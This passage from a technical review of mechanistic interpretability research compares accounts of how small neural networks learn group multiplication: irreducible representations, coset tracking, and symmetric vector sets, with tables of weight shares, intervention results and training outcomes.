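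4. The vectors e₁ − e₂ and e₂ − e₃ are not perpendicular, so they lie in the same space. The same goes for e₂ − e₃ and e₃ − e₄, and for e₃ − e₄ and e₄ − e₅. But these four vectors span all four dimensions, which leaves nothing for the other part.

With small changes to the distances, this argument works for every vector with five different entries. For example, w₁ − w₂ has about 2.85 bits of entropy, but given the three coordinates orthogonal to it, only its sign is unknown, which leaves one bit. The mutual information for that split is therefore about 1.85 bits, so the separability index is at most 1.85 and, by the argument above, greater than zero. The 120-point orbit is statistically irreducible in the stricter sense, and its mixture index is low.

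One can still describe it with the five directions b₁ to b₅. If a permutation σ sends the object in place j to place σ(j), the stored vector is

$$-2\,b_{\sigma(1)}-b_{\sigma(2)}+b_{\sigma(4)}+2\,b_{\sigma(5)}.$$

Each term records where one object went. The terms are meaningful, but they all use the same five directions and no two objects can go to the same place, so they don't give the perpendicular split that the definitions require. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require such a split, so its atoms can overlap.

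These results also depend on scale. The vector (−1.03, −1.01, −0.99, −0.97, 4) has five different entries, so its orbit has 120 points and its limiting mixture index is 1/5. But the points form five tight clumps of 24, and at ε = 0.1 a single slab holds four of the clumps, or 80 per cent of the points. A network that had learned the five-point orbit with a little noise would produce a similar pattern. Counting distinct points would then be misleading, and the index is informative only if the slab is thicker than the noise.

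## Which irreducible representations do networks trained on S5 learn?

Networks trained to multiply permutations in S5 usually learn the sign and standard representations, and some also learn other irreps of dimension four or five. In the founding study, Chughtai and colleagues analyzed one network in detail, then repeated the training from 50 random starting points and checked which irreps appeared.

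### Detecting an irrep in the weights

The subspaces spanned by the matrix entries of different irreps are orthogonal, so weight that counts towards one irrep can't also count towards another.

The proof uses the averaging trick again. Let ρ and σ be different irreps with orthogonal matrices, let M be any matrix of the right shape, and define

$$\bar M=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g}\rho(g)\,M\,\sigma(g)^{-1}.$$

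For every element h, reordering the sum gives ρ(h)M̄ = M̄σ(h). The vectors that M̄ sends to zero therefore form an invariant subspace for σ, and the vectors that M̄ produces form one for ρ. Both representations are irreducible, so M̄ is either zero or invertible. If it were invertible, ρ and σ would be the same irrep written in two bases, so it must be zero. Now choose M with a single 1 in row j and column l. Reading off one entry of the equation M̄ = 0 gives

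$$\sum_{g}\rho(g)_{ij}\,\sigma(g)_{kl}=0,$$

which means that every matrix entry of ρ is orthogonal to every matrix entry of σ.

Chughtai and colleagues measure each irrep's share of an embedding matrix by projecting the matrix onto an orthonormal basis for the irrep's subspace and comparing the size of the projection with that of the whole matrix. Even in a random matrix, each irrep has an average share of d²/|G|, which for S5 is 13.3 per cent for the standard representation and 30 per cent for the six-dimensional irrep.

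Hidden neurons need a slightly different test because their activations depend on both inputs. Each neuron has 14,400 values, one per input pair. The researchers first subtract the neuron's mean, which would otherwise inflate the result because ReLU outputs are never negative. They then project the values onto the entries of ρ(x), ρ(y) and ρ(xy) separately.

### The proposed algorithm

Chughtai and colleagues propose that the networks carry out an algorithm they call group composition via representations:

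1. The embeddings turn x and y into the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy).
3. For each candidate answer z, the output layer computes the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), which is the character χ(xyz⁻¹).

If z is the right answer, xyz⁻¹ is the identity, so the character takes its maximum value d, the dimension of the irrep. For an S5 irrep of dimension four or more, no other element reaches that maximum, so one such irrep is enough to solve the task.

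With the standard representation, the correct answer scores 4, the ten answers that differ from it by a single swap score 2, another 20 score 1, and the remaining 89 score 0 or −1. The sign representation can't solve the task by itself, because all 60 answers with the correct parity score +1. But adding the two characters with equal weight widens the gap between the correct answer and the best wrong answer from 2 to 3. The correct answer rises to 5, and the ten answers one swap away fall to 1 because they have the wrong parity. The best wrong answers are then the 20 that scored 1, which rise to 2.

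The cyclic groups are a special case. Their characters give scores of the form 2 cos(2πj(x + y − z)/n). Earlier work had found these scores in a network that adds modulo 113, and the frequencies in that network correspond to irreps.

A network can do steps 1 and 3 easily. Step 1 is a lookup table, and step 3 multiplies activations by fixed weights and adds the results, as any linear layer does. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, whereas each neuron only adds two numbers and applies a ReLU. For the sign representation, Chughtai and colleagues could trace how the network manages it. If s and t are the signs of x and y, then

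$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-s-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-s+t)=|s+t|-|s-t|=2st.$$

So four neurons are enough, and many of the trained networks had exactly four sign neurons. The researchers expected larger matrices to work similarly but did not trace a full circuit for them. Later work disputes this expectation and argues that the neurons track cosets instead.

### What the main network learned

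The algorithm predicts the network's logits, which are its scores before they are converted to probabilities, so one can test it without examining the network's internals. For each irrep, Chughtai and colleagues compute the cosine between the list of all 120³ logits, one for each combination of x, y and z, and the corresponding list of characters. They call this cosine the logit similarity, and they call an irrep "key" if its logit similarity exceeds 0.005.

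In the main S5 network, the logit similarity (a cosine) was 0.767 for the standard representation, 0.509 for the sign representation and zero for the rest. The characters of these two representations are orthogonal, so their squared cosines can be added, and together they explain 84.8 per cent of the variance of the scores. Keeping only that part of the scores reduced the loss on unseen pairs (a measure of how little probability the network gives to the right answer) by 70 per cent.

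The weights contain the same two irreps:

| Part of the network | Standard | Sign | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left embedding | 93.0% | 6.95% | 0.00% |
| Right embedding | 93.0% | 6.95% | 0.00% |
| Output weights | 84.5% | 9.58% | 5.96% |
| Average for random weights | 13.3% | 0.8% | 85.8% |

The embeddings use 17 of the 120 available dimensions, 16 for the standard representation and one for the sign representation. Of the 128 hidden neurons, 119 respond only to the standard representation, seven respond only to the sign representation, and two never activate.

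In the standard neurons, the entries of ρ(x) account for 39.6 per cent of the variance, those of ρ(y) for 37.1 per cent, and those of ρ(xy) for 11.3 per cent. The remaining 12 per cent fits none of the three. Of these three parts, only ρ(xy), the smallest, affects the loss. Deleting the ρ(x) and ρ(y) directions left the loss unchanged, but deleting the standard ρ(xy) directions raised it from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from giving all 120 answers equal probability. Deleting the sign ρ(xy) direction raised the loss only to 0.0009.

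Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the representation matrices. After a change of basis, the activations matched the entries of ρ(xy) for the standard representation with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. Replacing the relevant activations with the exact matrix entries cut the loss by 70 per cent.

This evidence is much stronger for which irreps the network uses than for the claim that it multiplies matrices. Any network that solves the task must have activations that depend on xy, and every function of xy is a sum of components from the seven irreps, so the informative result is how few of them the network uses. Once the hidden layer contains all 16 functions of xy from the standard irrep, a change of basis will turn them into a matrix regardless of how the network computed them.

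The network learned the sign representation after about 250 passes through the training data and the standard representation after about 50,000. By 2,000 passes, the network had memorised the training pairs. The circuit for the standard representation then formed gradually, while performance on unseen pairs stayed poor. That performance improved suddenly between about 87,000 and 120,000 passes, as weight decay removed the memorised solution. Researchers call such a delayed jump in generalisation grokking.

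### Fifty random starts

Across the 50 runs on S5, networks learned the sign and standard representations most often. They learned the sign-twisted standard representation and the two five-dimensional irreps less often, at roughly equal rates, and never learned the six-dimensional irrep. Networks most often had two key irreps, usually sign and standard, but some had more.

Networks trained on S5 commonly learned five-dimensional irreps, which Chughtai and colleagues had not expected. They measured an irrep's complexity by its number of independent matrix entries, d², and predicted that networks would learn nothing more complex than necessary. Four is the smallest dimension that distinguishes all the permutations, so each network should have learned one or both of the four-dimensional irreps, with an arbitrary choice between them. But networks learned the standard representation more often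 than its sign-twisted counterpart, even though the counterpart performs better for the same total size of weights.

Smaller irreps did tend to appear more often, which supports a weaker version of the idea. Chughtai and colleagues point out that dimension may be the wrong measure of simplicity. Weight decay makes a network trade accuracy against the size of its weights, and a higher-dimensional irrep may achieve a lower loss for the same total weight size.

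### Other groups and a second architecture

The researchers also trained four networks on each of seven groups, and did the same with a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. The groups included S5, A5 and S6, the group of all 720 permutations of six objects. S6 has four irreps of dimension five: the standard representation, its sign-twisted counterpart and two others, here called 5a and 5b. Its other irreps have dimensions 1, 1, 9, 9, 10, 10 and 16. Semicolons in the table separate different outcomes.

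| Group | Key irreps, one-hidden-layer network | Key irreps, transformer |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | Sign, standard (two runs); sign, standard, one five-dimensional; sign, standard, standard × sign, one five-dimensional | Sign, standard (two runs); sign, standard × sign (two runs) |
| S6 | Sign, standard, 5b; sign, standard, standard × sign, 5b; all four five-dimensional; sign and all four five-dimensional | Sign, 5b (three runs); 5b alone |
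| A5 | Four-dimensional, both three-dimensional (two runs); four-dimensional, five-dimensional, one three-dimensional; all four non-trivial irreps | Both three-dimensional (two runs); both three-dimensional, five-dimensional; four-dimensional alone |

The S6 results are consistent with networks tending to learn irreps of the smallest dimension that can distinguish all 720 permutations. That dimension is five, and no network had a key irrep of larger dimension. The key irreps accounted for at least 98.9 per cent of the input embeddings in every run, so the irreps of dimension 9, 10 and 16 together accounted for at most 1.1 per cent.

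Networks trained on A5 show that an irrep's dimension does not determine whether a network learns it or in what order. The three-dimensional irreps of A5 distinguish all 60 elements, yet one transformer learned only the four-dimensional irrep. Two of the one-hidden-layer networks learned the four-dimensional irrep before either three-dimensional one, and a third learned the five-dimensional irrep first.

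Some of this variation is unavoidable, by a symmetry argument. The networks receive each group element only as a position in a list, so relabelling the elements in a way that preserves all the products leaves the task unchanged. If such a relabelling exchanges two irreps, the networks must be equally likely to learn either. Relabelling every g in A5 as sgs⁻¹, where s is a swap from S5, exchanges the two three-dimensional irreps. S6 has an unusual relabelling that exchanges its standard representation with either 5a or 5b, and the other of those two with the sign-twisted standard representation. All four S6 transformers learned 5b and none learned its partner, which must therefore be luck. S5 has no relabelling that exchanges two irreps, so the preference for the standard representation over its sign-twisted counterpart needs another explanation.

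Chughtai and colleagues interpret their results in terms of universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features. In the strong form, the features are the same in every network. In the weak form, all networks follow common principles, but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily. The results support the weak form. Every network they studied learned irreps from the group's known list, but which ones, how many and in what order varied with the random initialization. Architecture also mattered, as transformers learned fewer irreps despite having more parameters. On S5, changing the hidden layer from 32 to 256 neurons had no noticeable effect on which irreps the networks learned, although some small networks replaced the sign representation with a larger irrep late in training.

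Interpretability researchers who study a single network can miss most of what other networks do. The main S5 network contained only two of the six non-trivial irreps, and the characters of those irreps explained an unusually large share of the variance in its scores. In the eight S5 runs from the comparison across groups, the characters of the key irreps explained between 39 and 85 per cent of the variance, averaging about 62 per cent. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the remainder to by-products of multiplying with ReLUs. That is plausible, since keeping only the ρ(xy) terms for the key irreps gave very low losses in all eight runs, but the algorithm still describes a typical network's scores less completely than the main example suggests.

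### Predictions from training theory

Two theoretical papers from 2026 try to derive which irreps win, and at first sight they disagree.

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a network that squares its neurons' inputs instead of applying a ReLU and trains on the complete multiplication table. They prove that, for any finite group and almost every random initialization, each neuron ends up with a single non-trivial irrep or a complex-conjugate pair. The proof uses an approximation to the loss that holds while the network's scores are small. The result gives a reason for the clean division into 119 standard neurons and seven sign neurons. The researchers saw the same pattern in a non-abelian group of 21 elements.

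He and colleagues also counted how many neurons learned each irrep in a wide network trained on S4. More neurons learned the larger irreps, even though small irreps can reach a higher value of the quantity that training maximises. He and colleagues attribute this to the starting weights. More of a random weight vector's length lies in irreps with more matrix entries, and competition during training amplifies this initial advantage.

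If this argument held for S5, networks should tend to learn the six-dimensional irrep, which starts with 30 per cent of the weights on average, but it never appeared in the 50 runs. Differences between the settings could explain the conflict. Chughtai and colleagues used ReLUs and weight decay, trained on only 40 per cent of the table, and counted networks rather than neurons. Weight decay seems the most likely cause, since it can remove an irrep that was initially strongest in many neurons, but neither study varies these factors one at a time.

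Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, find a bias in the opposite direction. Their networks multiply k elements at once and start with weights close to zero. The theory predicts that such a network learns one irrep at a time. If the inputs are one-hot lists and the irreps are real, the next irrep is the one with the largest value of

$$d^{-(k-1)/2}.$$

For products of two elements in S5, this gives 1 for the sign representation, 0.50 for the four-dimensional irreps, 0.45 for the five-dimensional ones and 0.41 for the six-dimensional one. The last three values are close together, and Marchetti and colleagues suggest that this is why the earlier experiments didn't show a clear order. With five elements, the value for the four-dimensional irreps would be 2.25 times the value for the six-dimensional one, instead of 1.22 times. The formula gives the standard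 representation and its sign-twisted counterpart the same value, so it can't explain the preference between them.

Marchetti and colleagues present this ordering as a form of strong universality, but it concerns the order in which networks learn irreps, not the final set. Their networks have to reproduce the encoded product exactly, which eventually requires every irrep present in the encoding. A network that only has to rank the right answer first can stop after learning one irrep of sufficient dimension. The two theories may also be compatible, because networks could learn small irreps first even if more neurons eventually represent large ones.

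### A sparse network trained on S4

In *Seeing Is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) trained networks in a way that made them easier to interpret. They assigned each neuron a position in space and penalised every connection according to its strength and length, which favours few, short connections. They also swapped neurons within a layer whenever this shortened the connections. After training on S4, only nine neurons in the embedding layer remained active, and the network still had 100% accuracy.

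Liu and colleagues' own appendix undermines their claim of exact agreement with the algorithm of Chughtai and colleagues. They base the claim on the number of neurons, nine, which is also the number of entries in a 3 × 3 matrix, and on S4 having a three-dimensional representation that distinguishes all its elements. But the best linear map they found from the nine matrix entries to the nine neurons left 56 per cent of the squared size of the embedding unexplained, and they got the same result from 100 starting points.

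The nine neurons cannot exactly match the nine-dimensional subspace spanned by the entries of the 3 × 3 matrices, because one neuron carries the sign representation, which is orthogonal to all of those entries. This leaves at most eight neurons to span the subspace. These eight are close to +1 or −1 on some group elements and zero on the rest, and the elements on which they are active correspond to subgroups or cosets of S4. The network could still combine several irreps, as Liu and colleagues conjecture. Projecting the nine neurons onto the subspaces of all five S4 irreps would show which ones.

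## Do these networks multiply matrices or track cosets?

Chughtai and colleagues traced how a network multiplies signs, but not how it multiplies the larger matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y). In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network on S5 and S6 and concluded that it doesn't multiply the larger matrices. In their view, each neuron checks whether the product xy lies in a particular coset, and the network finds the answer by combining many of these checks. Both teams found weights concentrated on a few irreps, but they disagree about the cause.

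### A neuron that checks for one coset

Each hidden neuron adds one number for x to one number for y and applies a ReLU. The example that Stander and colleagues give uses two subgroups: H₁, the permutations that leave the object in place 1 where it is, and H₅, which does the same for place 5. Let i be the place whose contents x moves to place 1, and let j be the place to which y moves the object in place 5. The neuron's number for x depends only on i, and its number for y depends only on j:

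| Value of i or j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for x, given i | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number for y, given j | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The permutations x with a given i form a right coset of H₁, and the permutations y with a given j form a left coset of H₅. The two numbers are 6 − 2i and 2j − 6, so they sum to 2(j − i), which is zero exactly when i = j. This happens exactly when xy sends the object in place 5 to place 1, because y moves that object to place j and x moves the object in place i to place 1. The 24 permutations that do this form both a right coset of H₁ and a left coset of H₅, so Stander and colleagues call them a shared coset.

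The ReLU loses part of this information because it turns negative sums into zero. When the neuron is active, the product is certainly outside the shared coset. But 15 of the 25 combinations of i and j give an output of zero, and only five of those put the product in the coset, a probability of one third. A second neuron with all the signs reversed is active when the first neuron's sum is negative, and the two outputs add up to 2|j − i|. When either neuron is active, its output weights favour the answers outside the coset.

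The sign neurons do the same with the two cosets of A5, the even and the odd permutations. These are easier to handle because the parities of x and y determine the parity of xy. The only other subgroups of S5 for which the cosets of x and y determine the coset of xy are the trivial subgroup and S5 itself, so for the rest the networks have to pair a right coset of one subgroup with a left coset of another.

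### Twenty-five checks identify a permutation

For each of the 25 pairs of a starting place and a destination, we can ask whether xy sends the object in the first place to the second. For any permutation, the answer is yes for five pairs, one per object, and together these five pairs identify the permutation. The neurons mostly indicate where the answer is no. Each active neuron counts against one coset, and the correct permutation is the only candidate that none of them counts against.

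Stander and colleagues found that the output weights come close to using this code. Other subgroups can replace the copies of S4, except A5, whose cosets reveal only parity. Every S5 network had at least a few neurons for the copies of S4, and a network that relied mainly on one kind of subgroup usually relied on those copies. Many networks mixed several kinds, and some subgroups appeared in only one or two neurons.

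The 25 answers also explain why the two accounts are hard to tell apart. Arranged in a 5 × 5 grid of zeros and ones, the answers form the permutation matrix of xy, which a change of basis turns into the standard matrix ρ(xy) together with a constant entry. Chughtai and colleagues recovered ρ(xy) from the hidden layer, but a network that only checked cosets would contain it too.

### Measuring concentration on cosets

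To find out which neurons behave like the example, Stander and colleagues measure how much a neuron's numbers vary within the cosets of a subgroup H. For a function f that assigns a number to each group element, the coset concentration is

$$C_H(f)=\frac{\sum_{gH}\mathrm{Var}\big[f|_{gH}\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[f]}.$$

The sum runs over the cosets of H, and f|gH is f restricted to one coset. The measure is zero if f is constant on every coset. It is 1 if H is the whole group, which makes 1 a natural threshold. The trivial subgroup must be left out because each of its cosets has one element, so every function would score zero. The formula adds the variances instead of averaging them, so a function unrelated to the five cosets of a copy of S4 would score close to 5.

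S5 has 156 subgroups and S6 has 1,455, few enough to test every subgroup on each neuron and keep the lowest score. Across 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, more than 99.2 per cent of neurons scored below 1. Stander and colleagues report that the vast majority of those scored below 10⁻⁶, though the median S5 network had 24 of its 128 neurons at or above 10⁻⁵.

The concentration develops late in training. One neuron ended up nearly constant on each coset of the 20-element subgroup F₂₀. Its score for that subgroup was 2.96 after 100,000 training steps and below 10⁻⁵ after 130,000. In the plotted training run, the median neuron's score fell sharply as the loss on unseen pairs became small.

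Stander and colleagues then removed the neurons that concentrated least. Without the neurons that scored 1 or more, 126 of the 128 S5 networks kept their accuracy, and the other two fell to 99 and 98 per cent. The median network still answered every pair correctly after losing 42 neurons, although accuracy had collapsed in many others by that threshold. So the coset neurons are enough to solve the task. But these neurons are also the irrep neurons, so we can't tell which description is right by removing the others.

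### Interventions, and a group without subgroups

Stander and colleagues regard their interventions on trained networks as the decisive evidence. Each intervention should either break or preserve a coset check. Swapping the left and right embedding matrices should break it, since one side encodes right cosets and the other left cosets. Reversing the sign of the numbers for x alone should also break it. In the example neuron, this changes the sum to 2(i + j − 6), which is zero for the wrong pairs. Reversing both signs should preserve the check, because the numbers still cancel for the right pairs.

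All of this happened. But Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53, where the coset account can't hold. Since 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups except the trivial one and itself. The results, each averaged over 128 runs, moved in the same directions:

| Change to the network | S5, accuracy | S5, loss | Modulo 53, accuracy | Modulo 53, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
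| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Swap the embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Reverse the left sign | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse the right sign | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU by absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.8% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

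The starting loss is higher for the cyclic group because its networks were trained for a shorter time. Addition doesn't depend on order, but swapping the embeddings ruins even these networks, because each embedding has to match its own half of the next layer.

The absolute-value result looked like the best evidence for cosets. Replacing the ReLU made the S5 networks' loss about five million times smaller, and Stander and colleagues call this a very strange property that matrix multiplication doesn't predict. It fits their account well, since |L + R| is a complete coset check in one neuron, whereas a ReLU gives only half of one. Wu and colleagues have a more general explanation. Any ReLU can be written as

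$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u)=\tfrac12\,(u+|u|).$$

In the circuits they find, the contributions from u/2 cancel across neurons and only those from |u|/2 remain. Replacing ReLU(u) with |u| therefore roughly doubles the scores, which lowers the loss of any network that is already nearly always right. Doubling the scores roughly squares a small loss. For the cyclic group, squaring the original loss of 0.0711 gives 0.0051, close to the 0.0045 measured after the replacement.

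Replacing ReLUs with absolute values would also double the output of the four-neuron sign circuit that Chughtai and colleagues traced, because its ReLUs combine into |s + t| − |s − t|. So at least for the sign representation, a network that does multiply would pass this test. Wu and colleagues conclude that such interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but only weak evidence for one. That seems right here, because a network with no cosets to track passed every test.

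### The case against matrix multiplication

Apart from the sign representation, Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the embeddings store representation matrices or that the hidden layer multiplies them. Their stronger argument is that counting cosets would also produce the observed correlation between the network's scores and the characters χ(xyz⁻¹), which the matrix account predicts.

For the 25 cosets above, the link is exact and takes three steps:

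1. Suppose the score of a candidate z is the number of cosets that contain both xy and z. Each coset consists of the permutations that send the object in one given place to one given destination, so the score is the number of objects that xy and z send to the same place.
2. Those are the objects that z⁻¹xy leaves unmoved. The standard character is the number of unmoved objects minus one, so the score is χ(z⁻¹xy) + 1.
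3. Since z⁻¹xy and xyz⁻¹ are conjugate, the score is also χ(xyz⁻¹) + 1.

So the correlation doesn't show which account is right. Trained networks don't weight the cosets this evenly, and Stander and colleagues prove a weaker result for the general case. A function that is constant on the left cosets of H has components only in irreps with a non-zero vector that every element of H fixes. When H is a copy of S4, these irreps are the trivial and standard representations, so neurons that check its cosets also concentrate on the standard representation.

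The activations are ambiguous too. In the main S5 network of Chughtai and colleagues, the entries of ρ(x), ρ(y) and ρ(xy) explained 39.6, 37.1 and 11.3 per cent of the variance of the standard neurons. Neither paper calculates these shares for a coset neuron, but they can be calculated for the example neuron, whose output is ReLU[2(j − i)], with all 25 combinations of i and j equally common. Of its variance, 38.8 per cent depends on i alone, 38.8 per cent on j alone, and 11.8 per cent on whether i = j, which is a property of xy. A neuron that only compares two positions therefore matches all three reported shares to within two percentage points. Other values for the cosets would give somewhat different shares, so the match supports the coset description but does not prove it.

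Stander and colleagues also list observations that they think only cosets explain. The strongest is the concentration itself, because the matrix account does not require a neuron to take the same value on all 24 elements of a coset. Another is that output weights have an average correlation of 0.814 between neurons that check the same coset, but −0.002 between neurons whose subgroups are merely conjugate. The high correlation supports the coset account. The near-zero one is much less informative, because different entries of one irrep's matrices are uncorrelated too.

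Third, subgroups far outnumber irreps and don't correspond to them one to one. A function that is constant on the cosets of D₁₀, a ten-element subgroup that acts as the symmetries of a pentagon, can contain the two five-dimensional irreps and the sign representation. The neurons for D₁₀ used one of the five-dimensional irreps in some runs and the second in others. Stander and colleagues conclude that the irrep is incidental, because the neurons track the same cosets either way.

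### Why does each neuron use a single irrep?

The D₁₀ neurons are also a problem for the coset account. If checking cosets were all that mattered, these neurons could mix the three representations freely, but each uses only one. The values on the cosets are arranged so that all the other contributions cancel. Stander and colleagues say they can't explain why, but they suspect a link to training's tendency to maximise the margin between the right answer and the rest.

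Wu and colleagues' main objection is that the theorem about cosets only restricts which irreps a neuron may contain. Stander and colleagues tabulate 17 types of subgroup, and only the copies of S4, F₂₀ and A5 leave a single non-trivial irrep. Even for these subgroups, the theorem allows a constant part, which the trained neurons lack.

Weight decay probably explains the missing constant. In the example, adding 5 to every number for x and subtracting 5 from every number for y would leave the sums unchanged but make the weights larger, which weight decay penalises. The D₁₀ neurons have no equally simple explanation.

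The coset account also leaves other choices open. Many sets of values cancel on the shared coset, and some would make poor checks, such as a set in which two of the five values were almost equal. The output weights only have to be lower on the coset than outside it, so they are largely undetermined. Stander and colleagues also don't discuss the output bias, which Wu and colleagues find to be large.

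Wu and colleagues tested how much these gaps matter by turning the account into a guarantee of accuracy. Their program builds an idealised network by replacing each neuron's numbers with their averages over the relevant cosets. It then calculates the smallest margin by which the idealised network scores the right answer above the others, and an upper limit on how far its scores can differ from the real network's. Wherever the margin is larger than the limit, the real network must be right. The program takes fewer steps than trying every input, so a good explanation should guarantee a high accuracy with less computation.

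For all 100 networks trained on S5, the coset account gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0 per cent. Retraining without the bias didn't raise the bound. Knowing each neuron's cosets is therefore not enough to establish that the network works, at least by this method. Wu and colleagues say this doesn't refute the account, because their program uses worst-case assumptions wherever the account gives no information, and some of those assumptions may be more pessimistic than necessary.

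Every network Wu and colleagues examined had both neurons that concentrate on cosets and neurons that use a single irrep. They propose a combined explanation, in which an irrep's matrices permute a small set of stored vectors.

### Groups chosen to separate the accounts

In 2026 Brook, a user of the online forum LessWrong, tried to settle the question using groups for which the two explanations might make different predictions. The results are unreviewed and come from what Brook describes as a first interpretability project.

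The main experiment compares two groups of 104 elements with identical character tables. One is the dihedral group of a regular 52-sided polygon. The other, the dicyclic group, has the same rotations, but each of its remaining elements gives a half turn when applied twice, whereas a reflection applied twice changes nothing. The dihedral group has 53 subgroups of order two and the dicyclic group has one. Each group has 25 two-dimensional complex irreps. All of the dihedral group's can be written with real matrices, but 13 of the dicyclic group's are quaternionic, which means that their characters are real but no choice of basis makes their matrices real. Because the two groups have the same characters, any difference between the trained networks must come from structure that characters don't capture.

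Brook trained small transformers on both groups from 138 random starts and made three comparisons.

The first was how easily the networks generalised. They did so in 129 runs on the dihedral group, after about 22,000 passes on average, and in 112 runs on the dicyclic group, after about 40,000. Neither account predicts this difference, which may depend on network size, since it nearly vanished in a few runs with networks four times as wide.

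The second comparison tested whether the networks track cosets. Brook used a linear classifier to read the coset of the product from the network's activations, then compared its accuracy with what the irreps in use would already allow. *Irreducible representations versus cosets*, an earlier write-up by Brook, gives average differences of −0.055 for the dihedral group and −0.044 for the dicyclic group. In the larger experiment, Brook again found no difference above zero for the transformers, and takes this to rule out any advantage for the coset account.

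That conclusion goes too far, for two reasons. First, the classifiers covered only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets coincide, while the circuits that Stander and colleagues describe mostly use subgroups that aren't normal. The test excluded the 52 subgroups generated by single reflections, which aren't normal and account for most of the difference between the two groups. Second, the coset account itself implies that a network's irreps carry the information about its cosets, so subtracting what the irreps explain would also remove a genuine coset signal.

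The third comparison looked for signs of matrix multiplication by measuring how much more of the variance in the scores the full matrices explain than their characters do. The earlier write-up reported no significant difference between the groups across 27 matched pairs of runs (p = 0.25) and called this "a real null, not an underpowered one". With 105 pairs, the extra share of variance explained was 0.063 for the dihedral group and 0.038 for the dicyclic group, a significant difference (p = 0.0019). This was the opposite of what the author had predicted, and a second architecture showed a difference in the same direction as the first. Brook has no explanation for the difference and doesn't count it as support for matrix multiplication.

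Larger irreps should leave more room for such a difference, so the author also tried the Heisenberg group of 125 elements, which has four irreps of dimension five. The author planned to compare it with another group with the same character table, but the first network never generalised. *Irreducible representations versus cosets* reports about 11 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs after a million passes, compared with 0.8 per cent for guessing. Shorter runs with more weight decay and more training data reached at most 15 per cent, and accuracy in the best run was still rising when it ended.

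Networks trained on S5 regularly learn five-dimensional irreps, so this failure doesn't show that such irreps are too hard to learn. But the Heisenberg group's five-dimensional irreps are complex, so a network with real weights needs ten dimensions for each conjugate pair. Storing all the matrix entries of one pair takes 50 dimensions, and these transformers had only 64. In the earlier write-up, networks trained on a group of 104 elements with four-dimensional irreps never generalised. In Brook's later preliminary runs on a group of that size with irreps of that dimension, networks generalised reliably once they were trained on more of the multiplication table.

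## What shape do the learned vectors form, and what does one neuron read?

Wu and colleagues found that the weights of many trained networks come from a small, symmetric set of vectors. The vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron for S4 and an icosahedron for A5. For S5, they point to five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The irrep's matrices permute these vectors, and each neuron reads one coordinate. This structure explains why Chughtai and colleagues saw a single irrep in each neuron and why Stander and colleagues saw cosets. It fits 55 of the 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained on S5.

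### Recovering the vectors from the weights

If a function on the group uses only the matrix entries of an irrep ρ, it has the form tr(ρ(g)M) for some d × d matrix M. Wu and colleagues therefore fitted three matrices to each neuron: A for its left weights, B for its right weights and C for its output weights. In the standard representation of S5 each matrix has sixteen entries, which leaves room for 48 independent numbers per neuron. The trained neurons were much simpler:

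1. C is close to a positive multiple of the product BA.
2. Each matrix has rank one, so it is a column vector times a row vector. If A = abᵀ, the left weight tr(ρ(x)abᵀ) equals bᵀρ(x)a.
3. The vector a in A appears in B as well, and it is nearly the same in every neuron that uses the irrep.
4. The other vector in A falls into one of a few tight clusters, and so does the other vector in B. The clusters from B are the negatives of those from A.

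The researchers then applied ρ(x) to every cluster centre, for every x in the group, and confirmed that the result was close to another centre. They needed this check because five unrelated categories can also produce five evenly spaced vectors, but the group's matrices wouldn't necessarily map those vectors to one another.

Wu and colleagues define a ρ-set as a finite set of vectors that an irrep's matrices permute. The four corners of a tetrahedron form a ρ-set for the three-dimensional standard representation of S4, and the twelve corners of an icosahedron form one for a three-dimensional irrep of A5. The five vectors b₁ to b₅ described earlier form a ρ-set for S5.

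The link with the two older accounts is exact for a single set of weights. If a function on the group uses only one irrep and is constant on the cosets of some subgroup, it must have the form aᵀρ(g)b, where b belongs to a ρ-set. The converse also holds if some non-identity element fixes b. Neither property alone guarantees this form. For example, the standard character of S5 uses one irrep, but it reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it isn't constant on the cosets of any non-trivial subgroup.

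### The weights of one neuron

Let b and b′ be two members of a ρ-set, possibly the same one. Up to scaling, the neuron for this pair has the left, right and output weights

$$l(x)=b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a,\qquad r(y)=-a^{\top}\rho(y)\,b',\qquad u(z)=-b^{\top}\rho(z)\,b'.$$

A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair, so five vectors need 25 neurons. Trained networks often have several neurons for one pair, with the same combined strength for each pair. The score that the circuit gives to a candidate answer z is

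$$f(z\mid x,y)=-\sum_{b,\,b'}b^{\top}\rho(z)b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\,b^{\top}\rho(x)a-a^{\top}\rho(y)b'\,\big].$$

The following example uses the standard representation of S5, with a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4) chosen for illustration. Its numbers are calculated from the formula, not measured in a trained network.

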